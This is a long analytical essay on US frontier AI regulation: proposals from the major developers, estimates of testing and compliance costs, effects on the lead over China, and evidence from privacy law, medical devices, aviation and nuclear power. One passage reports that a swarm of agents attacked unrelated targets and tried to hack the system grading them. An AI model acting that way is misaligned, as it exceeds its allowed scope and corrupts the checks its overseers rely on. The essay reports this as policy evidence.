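Rules might also prevent an accident that turns the public against the industry. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) warns that trading safety for speed would lead to mishaps and a backlash like the one against big technology companies in 2018. Nguyen adds that a law written after a disaster would cost companies far more than one written calmly beforehand.

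Nguyen's example of a smaller failure is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread quickly in January 2026. Within days, researchers found more than 230 malicious packages in its official add-on registry and ways to hijack the agent itself. Some businesses have since banned it.

The 2018 backlash is a less worrying comparison than it sounds, because Facebook was at the center of it and still grew its revenue by more than a quarter the following year. Customers may complain about a technology and keep using it. An AI accident that killed people would surely hurt the industry more, but nobody knows how much more.

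A bigger doubt is whether the rules would prevent the accident. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. California's law was already in force, so a duty to publish a safety framework evidently isn't enough. This argument therefore better supports rules that require outside testing or let officials hold a model back.

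### A floor under competition

If one company spends six extra weeks testing a model, its customers may go to a rival that doesn't. Every company then has a reason to test less than it would like, which Amodei calls a "race to the bottom". A law that requires the extra six weeks from every company would keep the careful ones from losing customers this way.

Many people inside the industry describe this pressure. In July 2026, employees and executives of the leading laboratories signed a statement saying that no company or country wants to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if its competitors verifiably did the same. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products risk breaking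 antitrust law, a problem that a statute would avoid.

Amodei thinks competition can also push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies usually took more interest in the practice afterward. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but doubts the strategy behind it, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that encourages everyone else to go faster. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

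Legal minimum safety standards would do more for safety than for competitiveness, because they wouldn't apply outside the United States. Six weeks of mandatory testing wouldn't change how American companies rank against one another, but it could let the Chinese developer Moonshot gain six weeks on all of them. The standards would help the United States compete with China only if Chinese developers faced similar limits or buyers rewarded the extra testing.

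### What the developers are asking for

The heads of the three leading developers now all want some oversight of the most powerful models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that could stop a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which the securities industry funds and the government oversees. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies countries and companies.

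Amodei used to ask only for transparency, because he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. In his June essay, he says the time for transparency alone has passed. He calls for models above a compute threshold to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those dangers and with protections against political favoritism.

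In September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked governments to make other companies do the same. The November essay proposes a law that would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

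OpenAI's blueprint would require the audits and incident reports that Lehane favors. It would also require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Beier and MacCarthy propose a similar deadline for licenses based on independent audits. A license would count as approved if the agency didn't decide within a set time. Such deadlines limit delay, but they could weaken the certificate, because a buyer would need to know whether the model had passed its review or the agency had run out of time.

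Critics suspect the companies of asking for rules that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, makes this charge against Anthropic. He notes that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei invites this suspicion in his September essay by promising that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since the leading company would stay ahead if everyone slowed down equally.

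Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to Amodei's comparison between Anthropic's outside evaluators and supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. That is a good criticism of Anthropic's voluntary promise, but it is an argument for binding rules, which Amodei is also asking for.

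Amodei supports giving the government power to block releases, even though that power is a serious threat to any leading developer, including his own company. OpenAI opposes it and wants federal law to replace the states' frontier laws. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for harm they carelessly cause. OpenAI's position on both points is more convenient for a large developer.

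OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that haven't had a recognized safety evaluation. The security case for this is strong, but the rule would also shut some competitors out of a very large market.

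## How much safety rules cost frontier developers in money and time

Testing a frontier model costs very little compared with training one. Supporters and critics of safety rules mostly agree on that. They disagree about whether this cost is the right thing to measure, because rules can also slow a company down, and the United States leads China by only months.

### The cost of testing

In 2024, Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million that Wilson gave for GPT-4. The $235,000 estimate is now out of date because testers have to watch AI agents carry out long tasks, which takes more staff and computing power than checking answers to questions.

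In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander made a much larger estimate of what testing would cost under laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run similar tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, which would make testing 0.1% of the training cost.

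People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He then added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

The $25 billion is the least certain number here. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that training programs for 2026 models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to between $1 billion and $3 billion per model in late 2027. If a model costs $500 million to train, Alexander's $25 million is 5% of the cost, and multiplying by ten for friction gives 50%. That seems implausibly high for a law that mostly requires tests and published documents, but nobody has measured the friction, and the answer depends heavily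 on it.

Estimates of a model's cost also depend on what they include. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at $41 million, about half of Wilson's figure. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the same model at €457 million because it includes a year of salaries and the full price of the chips. A million-dollar test is more than 2% of the lowest figure and about 0.2% of the highest. The lowest figure probably makes rules look too expensive, since developers also pay for failed experiments and staff.

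### Official estimates of compliance costs

Governments have said more about their own costs than about developers' costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) examined SB 53 in August 2025, when the bill still required yearly audits from 2030. The committee reported that the state's Justice Department would need about $2 million a year for eight staff, but did not estimate the companies' costs.

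The Biden administration proposed that companies report every quarter on their plans, security and test results if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations or own very large computing clusters. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. That is about 333 hours per company if the rule covers 15, or 1,000 if it covers five.

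*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three trade groups thought the estimate was far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, distrusts official estimates in general and cites a federal review of 200 of them. One understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

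Rinehart instead asked chatbots to estimate how many hours the federal rule would take each company in the first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, then used the same method on an early version of the RAISE Act that included regular outside audits. Those estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that.

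A chatbot's guess is weak evidence of what compliance costs, but even the highest guess, 2,810 hours, is a small expense for the companies affected. At $500 an hour, it comes to $1.4 million, less than 0.3% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the act's full duties. Rinehart's other objections to the act may be stronger than the one about cost.

Developers may also have to pay for the regulator. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large developers for the costs of running the law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission on frontier AI would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fees, assessments and penalties would cover most of it. If five companies split a bill of $50 million, each would pay $10 million, which is much more than Rinehart's figure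 for paperwork but less than half of Alexander's figure for testing.

The Future Society's estimate for Europe is lower still. It covered the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation, including five extra staff for several months per model, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. The group wanted even stricter rules, so it had a reason to find the cost small, though it assumed San Francisco salaries, which would raise the estimate. The code of practice that the EU eventually issued gives no figure. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that assessing and reducing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources."

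### Converting money into days

Alexander bases his case on compute. He says the United States has about ten times as much as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. If rules add 2% to the cost of training, American developers can afford a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

He stops there, but his numbers also give an answer in days. Suppose every tenfold step in compute is worth the same amount of time, so that a hundredfold advantage would be worth twice as much as a tenfold one. The lead in time then depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 9.8 is about 0.991, so the United States loses 0.9% of its lead. That is three days out of one year, or six days out of two. Larger costs work the same way:

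| Added to training cost | Compute lead that remains | Time lost if tenfold is worth one year | Time lost if tenfold is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 days | 6 days |
| 5% | 9.5-fold | 8 days | 15 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 6.7-fold | 64 days | 129 days |

The loss in the first row is too small to notice, but the last would be serious. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds if his estimate is five times too low, but not if it is 25 times too low.

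His estimate of one to two years looks too long. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of only seven months, adding 2% to costs would set a developer back less than two days. The tenfold advantage is more plausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

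The calculation assumes that every dollar spent on compliance comes out of the training budget. A company with eager investors might raise more money instead, and then the lead wouldn't shrink. It also assumes that Chinese developers pay nothing, which is fairly realistic. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's assessment, points out that New York's attorney general has no practical way to enforce the act against a Chinese developer with no American presence. Even so, losing a few days is tiny compared with other influences on the lead, such as chip export policy, which Alexander thinks matters far more.

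### Why delay matters more than money

Suppose a law made developers wait 30 days for an official review before each release. If all work stopped during the review, a company would lose five to ten times as much time as it would from Alexander's 2% cost increase. To cause the same delay through cost alone, rules would have to raise the price of training by 10% to 21%. Thirty days is about a seventh of a seven-month lead.

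Delay is also expensive. If a company has $1 billion in monthly sales and a new model that would raise them by a fifth, releasing it 30 days late could cost $200 million, eight times Alexander's whole testing budget.

Work wouldn't have to stop during the review, however, as long as engineers could keep using the new model internally. The review can also overlap with tests the company would have run anyway. If those tests take three weeks and officials start at the same time, a 30-day review adds only nine days.

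Delaying a release can also slow rivals. Chinese developers can't distill a model they can't access, so those who depend on copying American outputs would have to wait too. The American lead in capability might hardly change, although the best American model on sale would be a month older. The delay wouldn't slow a rival that makes its own advances, and this reasoning wouldn't apply to a rule that restricted training or internal use.

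The state laws impose no wait of this kind. New York's amended act requires developers to publish their report before or at the time of a release, and it allows them to use the model documentation that many of them already publish. The June 2026 block on two Anthropic models came from export controls, not a safety law.

Some proposals have no fixed waiting period, which makes the delay they would cause much harder to predict. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a month, perhaps at 1%, with outside assessors judging whether the company stays below the cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The developer can meet a strict cap with little delay if its safety research is productive,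 but the same cap can require years of delay if it is not. With a fixed waiting period, everyone knows how long the delay will last but not how much safety it will provide.

### Krishnan's objection

Rohit Krishnan, another essayist, accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't separate safety work from its other work. Engineers have to answer the evaluators' questions, wait for approvals and change their plans. Each experiment takes a little longer, and Krishnan thinks this delay matters more than the evaluators' salaries.

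Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5% of the staff, but he says the strain on the business is far greater than that. He concedes that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

Krishnan adds that more compliance work might put off the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire. Vague laws add to that work, because companies that don't know what a rule requires tend to do more than they need to. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks. He thinks these indirect costs compound and end up much larger than the direct ones.

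Krishnan leaves out that Alexander had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for friction, but Krishnan's point about speed would hold even with a larger multiplier. A 2% rise in training costs shortens the lead once, by a few days, while a company that works 2% more slowly loses another week every year. A 10% slowdown would take more than five weeks a year, and a seven-month lead would be gone in about six years if Chinese developers maintained their pace.

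Krishnan lacks evidence that frontier rules slow companies by anything like 10%. The Facebook example shows how many lawyers the company employs but doesn't measure how much they slow it down, and most of their work has nothing to do with safety testing. The worry about talent is also doubtful. A reader who knows many AI researchers replied to the essay that these researchers generally want to build powerful AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Anthropic asks for more regulation than its main rivals and still makes some of the best models. However, researchers who care about safety can still hate the paperwork that comes with rules.

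The evidence of legal uncertainty is better. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Before the act took effect, legislators reduced the uncertainty by bringing the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change could make it easier to comply in both states.

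The two writers also imagine different futures. If AI systems soon improve themselves rapidly, even a small delay could decide who leads, and the frictions Krishnan describes would matter a lot. Krishnan thinks that if progress is gradual, the result depends more on whether rules slow the use of AI and whether the American compute advantage lasts. He doesn't put much weight on rapid self-improvement. He says that whistleblower protections and testing before release can be helpful, although he isn't sure what whistleblowers would report. Those measures make up a good part of SB 53, so he and Alexander disagree mostly about laws that might follow it.

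Frontier developers already have most of the data that could settle how much safety rules cost them. They know when each model finished training, passed their own tests and was released. If the time between passing the tests and release grew after a rule took effect, and the extra days went on paperwork rather than on fixing problems, Krishnan would be right about friction. The number of experiments per researcher would show whether work inside the company had slowed. Developers could also publish what they spend on evaluation, which would replace Alexander's guess about two nonprofits with an actual figure.

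Public measures of the lead are much less useful for estimating what the rules cost developers. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, the month California's law took effect. The law could explain why the gap is so small, but so could distillation, better chips or a good year for Chinese research. The law also applied to every leading American developer at once, so there is no similar company to compare them with. The best comparison might be between developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, although there are very few of either.

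### Small developers

Very small companies don't train frontier models. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that a model at the 10²⁶ threshold needed an investment of about €2 billion. Chips have improved since then, but the investment is still far beyond a startup with twenty employees. The Commerce Department likewise expected its proposed reporting rule to have no significant effect on small businesses.

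A company that crosses the compute threshold has some duties even if its revenue is low. In California it must report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. In New York it must also publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, which might take an afternoon. New York counts compute from later fine-tuning toward the threshold, along with compute from the original training run. This could worry a startup that adapts another developer's large open-weight model, though the act seems to count only the compute the startup used itself.

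Compliance costs are a bigger concern for mid-sized challengers than for the largest developers, because much of the cost is fixed. The Future Society estimates that a model trained with a hundredth of the compute of a larger one still costs more than half as much to bring into compliance. Compliance therefore takes up 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model, compared with 0.07% for the larger one.

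The proposed FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits from developers that spend as little as $1 billion on AI development over three years. If such a company had to match Alexander's $25 million a year for testing, testing would take 7.5% of that spending. At The Future Society's €1.4 million per model, the expense would be negligible. The burden depends heavily on whether regulators expect a challenger to run the same testing program as OpenAI.

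Open-source developers objected strongly to the original RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, called the act's rules "unworkable" for them and warned that companies might move research out of New York. Legislators have since narrowed the act.

The costs for small businesses are clearer under rules on AI applications. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says California's privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules will together cost each small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. Germany's statistics office estimated that bringing one high-risk AI system into compliance with the EU's AI Act would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year.

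Rinehart reports that economists working for California estimated that the state's rules on risk assessments and automated decisions would cost about $1 billion in the first year. If 15 frontier developers each spent Alexander's figure of $25 million on testing, the total would be $375 million. Application-level rules in one state could cost almost three times as much as frontier testing for the whole country, and the businesses paying for them would have far less money to spare.

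## What regulation did to competitiveness in other industries

California's frontier AI law took effect less than a year ago, too recently to show how it affects competitiveness, so both sides argue from other industries. Opponents of safety rules cite European privacy law, while supporters cite aviation and medicine. Economists have studied several of these cases closely, and their results vary a lot with the rule's design and the companies it covers.

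### The Porter hypothesis

The best-known argument that strict rules can help companies comes from Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that well-designed pollution rules push companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. Economists objected that profit-seeking companies would already have made any improvement that paid for itself. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited attention and poor information. When companies joined a voluntary federal program that advised them on lighting, nearly 80% of the upgrades paid for themselves within two years, but the companies hadn't made them before joining.

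Most of their evidence comes from individual companies. Dow Chemical, for example, had to close some wastewater ponds, so it redesigned a process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. They also cite a survey of 29 chemical plants in which only one of 181 waste-reduction projects raised costs. But the plants chose those projects, so the survey can't show what happens when a rule applies and there is no cheap fix. Critics Palmer, Oates and Portney looked at national totals instead. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the savings at less than $2 billion.

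Economists now separate two forms of the Porter hypothesis. The weak form is that rules make companies innovate, and the strong form is that rules make them perform better. A company could invent a cleaner process, patent it and still end up poorer than it would have been without the rule.

The weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation spurs innovation, has decent support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and found that environmental rules generally increased green innovation. The strong form, that regulation improves competitiveness, has less support. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Some estimates were positive and others negative, but the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive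 effects were more common for whole states and countries than for single companies or industries. One possible reason, described by the OECD, is that strict rules can shift production from weak companies to better ones. Another possible reason is that prosperous countries adopt stricter rules.

These results give little support to the view that regulation ruins industries, and predictions of ruin have a poor record. Porter and van der Linde recall that Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, warned that the Clean Air Act of 1970 would halt American car production after January 1, 1975. When a later law required power plants to hold tradable permits for their sulfur dioxide emissions, analysts expected the permits to trade at $300 to $600 a ton or more in the first phase, but they traded at $170 to $250.

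Porter's argument is hard to apply to AI because it depends on pollution being waste. A factory that emits less solvent usually buys less solvent, but a developer that tests whether its model can help build a weapon saves nothing comparable. Safety research does sometimes improve the product. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the training method, based on people's ratings of a model's answers, that turned language models into useful chatbots, but no law required that work. Testing rules would probably lead to better tests, as the weak form predicts, but there is little reason to expect the tests to pay for themselves.

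### Privacy law and European startups

Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. It restricts how companies use the personal data of EU residents and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

Economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in European and American startups from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, monthly deals in EU startups fell 26.1% relative to deals in American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS. The drop was about 31% for startups that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for startups no more than three years old.

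A comparison like this can exaggerate the damage. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month and the law moved ten of Europe's deals to the United States. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals but would be 18% behind the United States. The economists found a similar drop when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, though, so this exaggeration probably explains only part of the drop. A bigger limitation is that the data cover less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was largest in the first six months.

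A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a more careful design, comparing data-dependent industries with others on both sides of the Atlantic. This controls for anything that affected all European startups equally, such as a weak economy. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone. The evidence that the GDPR discouraged investment in young European companies is therefore fairly strong.

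The evidence on apps is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had about 3.3% of the market, so few people missed them. The loss of new apps matters more because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total.

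The study has no real control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes this to Google, which in 2018 began removing outdated apps for the first time in its store's ten years. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth after the law took effect, much as it had before. Google's removals convincingly explain most of the disappearances, but they explain the drop in new apps less well, because Janßen and colleagues found that new arrivals fell by half in Apple's store too.

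If the GDPR did cause these losses, it hurt foreign developers about as much as European ones, since it applies to anyone with users in the EU. The losses would be bad for people who use apps but wouldn't put European developers at a disadvantage. Europe did, however, lose ground to the United States in venture funding.

The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' data, including startups with three employees. It is therefore a useful warning about application-level rules such as Colorado's AI Act, but a poor guide to frontier laws, which mostly exempt small companies.

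### French companies that stop at 49 employees

Exempting small companies from a regulation can discourage some of them from growing, because they would lose the exemption. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French companies have just under 50 employees.

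*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, shows that these companies also innovate less. The share of companies with new patents drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Companies of that size might differ in other ways, so the economists also looked at how companies responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

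The whole loss was in incremental patents. A company with a small improvement may decide that growing to 50 employees isn't worth the extra rules, but one with a major invention expects to grow far beyond that size and goes ahead.

The thresholds in frontier AI laws could have a similar effect. Few companies would turn away customers to stay under $500 million in revenue, but a developer can easily plan a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid a threshold of 10²⁶. If a tenfold increase in compute puts a developer seven months ahead, as in the earlier calculation, using 10% less would set it back only about ten days. A company trying to match OpenAI would have to cross the threshold eventually, so the incentive to stay below it would mostly affect followers, including some American open-weight developers.

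### Medical devices

Sacks warns of an "FDA for AI", so the actual FDA's effect on innovation is relevant evidence. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Makers of high-risk Class III devices generally need clinical evidence to win approval, which costs $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices typically have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register. These averages are rough because they come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young.

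Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class and compared them with similar types that it didn't move. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%. Small companies with little regulatory experience increased their innovation most. A move from Class II to Class I had a modest effect on patents, but the number of new companies rose by 72% and the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32%.

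The largest percentages partly reflect low starting points, though the effects are still large. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier version, Fiedler reports that after the move out of Class III, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of eight, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

More surprisingly, Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and other adverse events after a move from Class III to Class II, although Fiedler describes those results as mixed and somewhat noisy. After a move from Class II to Class I, serious events became less common. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had helped manufacturers defend themselves in court, and that once they lost that defense, large companies had more to fear from lawsuits and took more care. If Rogers is right, Congress should be wary of any AI law that protects companies that follow its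 rules from lawsuits.

This is strong evidence for Sacks's worry about requiring approval for every model. It is weaker evidence against lighter rules, because a device that moves to Class II still goes through a government review. Rogers also studied established devices whose failures were mostly understood, and warns that relaxing the rules too early in a device's life can raise risk. Developers are still discovering how frontier models fail, so the models are more like the novel devices the FDA puts in Class III.

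Approval can also penalize the first company to market. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to market waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed. That is about as long as the average American lead over China that Epoch AI reports. The review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out that patent terms run from filing, so a longer approval process leaves less time for protected sales. AI models become outdated much faster than patents expire, so the same delay would use up far more of a model's commercial life.

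### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Supporters of safety rules prefer to cite aviation. Nguyen argues that the United States built its lead in the industry by learning publicly from failure. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, and pilots can report near misses without fear of punishment. Foreign airlines adopted American standards because their insurers and partners wanted them to. American airlines opposed reporting requirements at first but later benefited from their safety records.

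This is a plausible history, but Nguyen doesn't measure how much the rules contributed. American manufacturers also had a huge domestic market and decades of military contracts. It would be hard to separate those advantages from the effect of good regulation.

The Boeing 737 MAX provides a better test, because the value of American certification suddenly fell. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking.

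Foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead, but China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash in March 2019, and Europe followed before the FAA grounded it on March 13. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator finished its own review before clearing it in January 2021. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, though bad relations with Washington may have contributed to the delay. Boeing delivered 380 planes in 2019, down from 806 the year before, while its European rival Airbus delivered 863.

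Airlines would have avoided a plane with a fatal flaw whoever had certified it, so not all of the lost sales came from lost trust in the FAA. The separate European review is better evidence of that lost trust. A certificate helps exports only while foreigners believe its issuers checked the product properly, and that belief is slow to recover. The same problem could arise under the FRONTIER Act, because the largest developers would hire the verifiers who judge their safeguards. A federal license for verifiers may help, but the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking were also under federal supervision.

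### Drug approval

American drug companies lead the world under one of its strictest approval systems, so strict rules don't prevent leadership. It is harder to show that the rules caused that lead, since American companies also benefit from high domestic prices and generous public research funding.

Congress created the modern drug approval system in 1962, when it began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same years, so the law may not be the only cause. Rogers notes that defenders of strict review argue instead that approval increases demand because patients and doctors trust the product. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry*, a commentary,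 also credits regulation with helping British drug companies innovate in the twentieth century, but gives no figure for how much it helped.

Stern notes that earlier studies found a regulatory advantage for the first drug of its kind, the opposite of the penalty for new devices. "FDA for AI" is therefore a vague warning, because the FDA has had opposite effects on pioneers in the two industries.

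### Accidents and the rules that follow

The drug law of 1962 was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Most of them were born in Europe, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug in the United States, but Congress still tightened the American rules. An AI disaster abroad could likewise lead to stricter rules for American developers, even if their own safeguards had worked.

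Nuclear power, the usual example of a technology that never recovered from its accidents, was already in decline in the United States before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities had been canceling reactors for several years because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident made the decline worse. It released little radiation, and studies have not shown that it killed anyone, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements, some of them on plants already under construction, which added to delays and costs.

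The reaction to the Fukushima disaster of 2011 was stronger. Japan shut down all its reactors within about 14 months and has restarted them slowly. Germany closed eight reactors almost immediately and the last three in 2023, although no German plant had had an accident. China paused approvals of new reactors for about a year and a half, then went back to building more than any other country. If an AI accident frightened democracies more than China's government, the United States could lose more time to the backlash than it would have lost to testing.

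Nguyen is probably right that rules written after a disaster tend to cost more. The nuclear cases give less reason to think that early rules prevent disasters. Three Mile Island had a full-time federal regulator. Fukushima's operator in Japan also had a full-time regulator, but a parliamentary commission later blamed the accident on collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. The risk of a backlash is a reason for early rules only if those rules are good enough to make an accident less likely.

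### Features that make a rule helpful or harmful

Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel a device was, but fell meaningfully when the FDA published objective guidelines for what it wanted to see. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what the FDA wanted rather than from the difficulty of providing it.

The GDPR created the same kind of uncertainty. In an earlier draft of the paper on American investors, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain that startups couldn't tell which products complied, because the law relied on broad principles that courts had not yet interpreted. Many startups planned to copy the large platforms, but the platforms often announced their approach only around the day the law took effect. Current frontier AI laws are clear about paperwork and deadlines. Developers would face more uncertainty under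 the FRONTIER Act, because a verifier would decide whether their safeguards were "adequate". Published tests with stated passing scores would reduce that uncertainty, though developers might then train their models to pass the tests.

Companies also cope better with a delay they can plan for. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes research on genetically modified crops in which companies suspended investment when decisions took longer than six years, but not when regulators were consistent and timely. For new foods, an approval process of 12 to 18 months still left companies with an average return of 21.3%, within their usual target of 15% to 25%. AI developers couldn't tolerate a wait that long, but the same principle probably applies to them. A review that always ends after 30 days is easier to plan around than a rule that lets regulators block models without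 notice.

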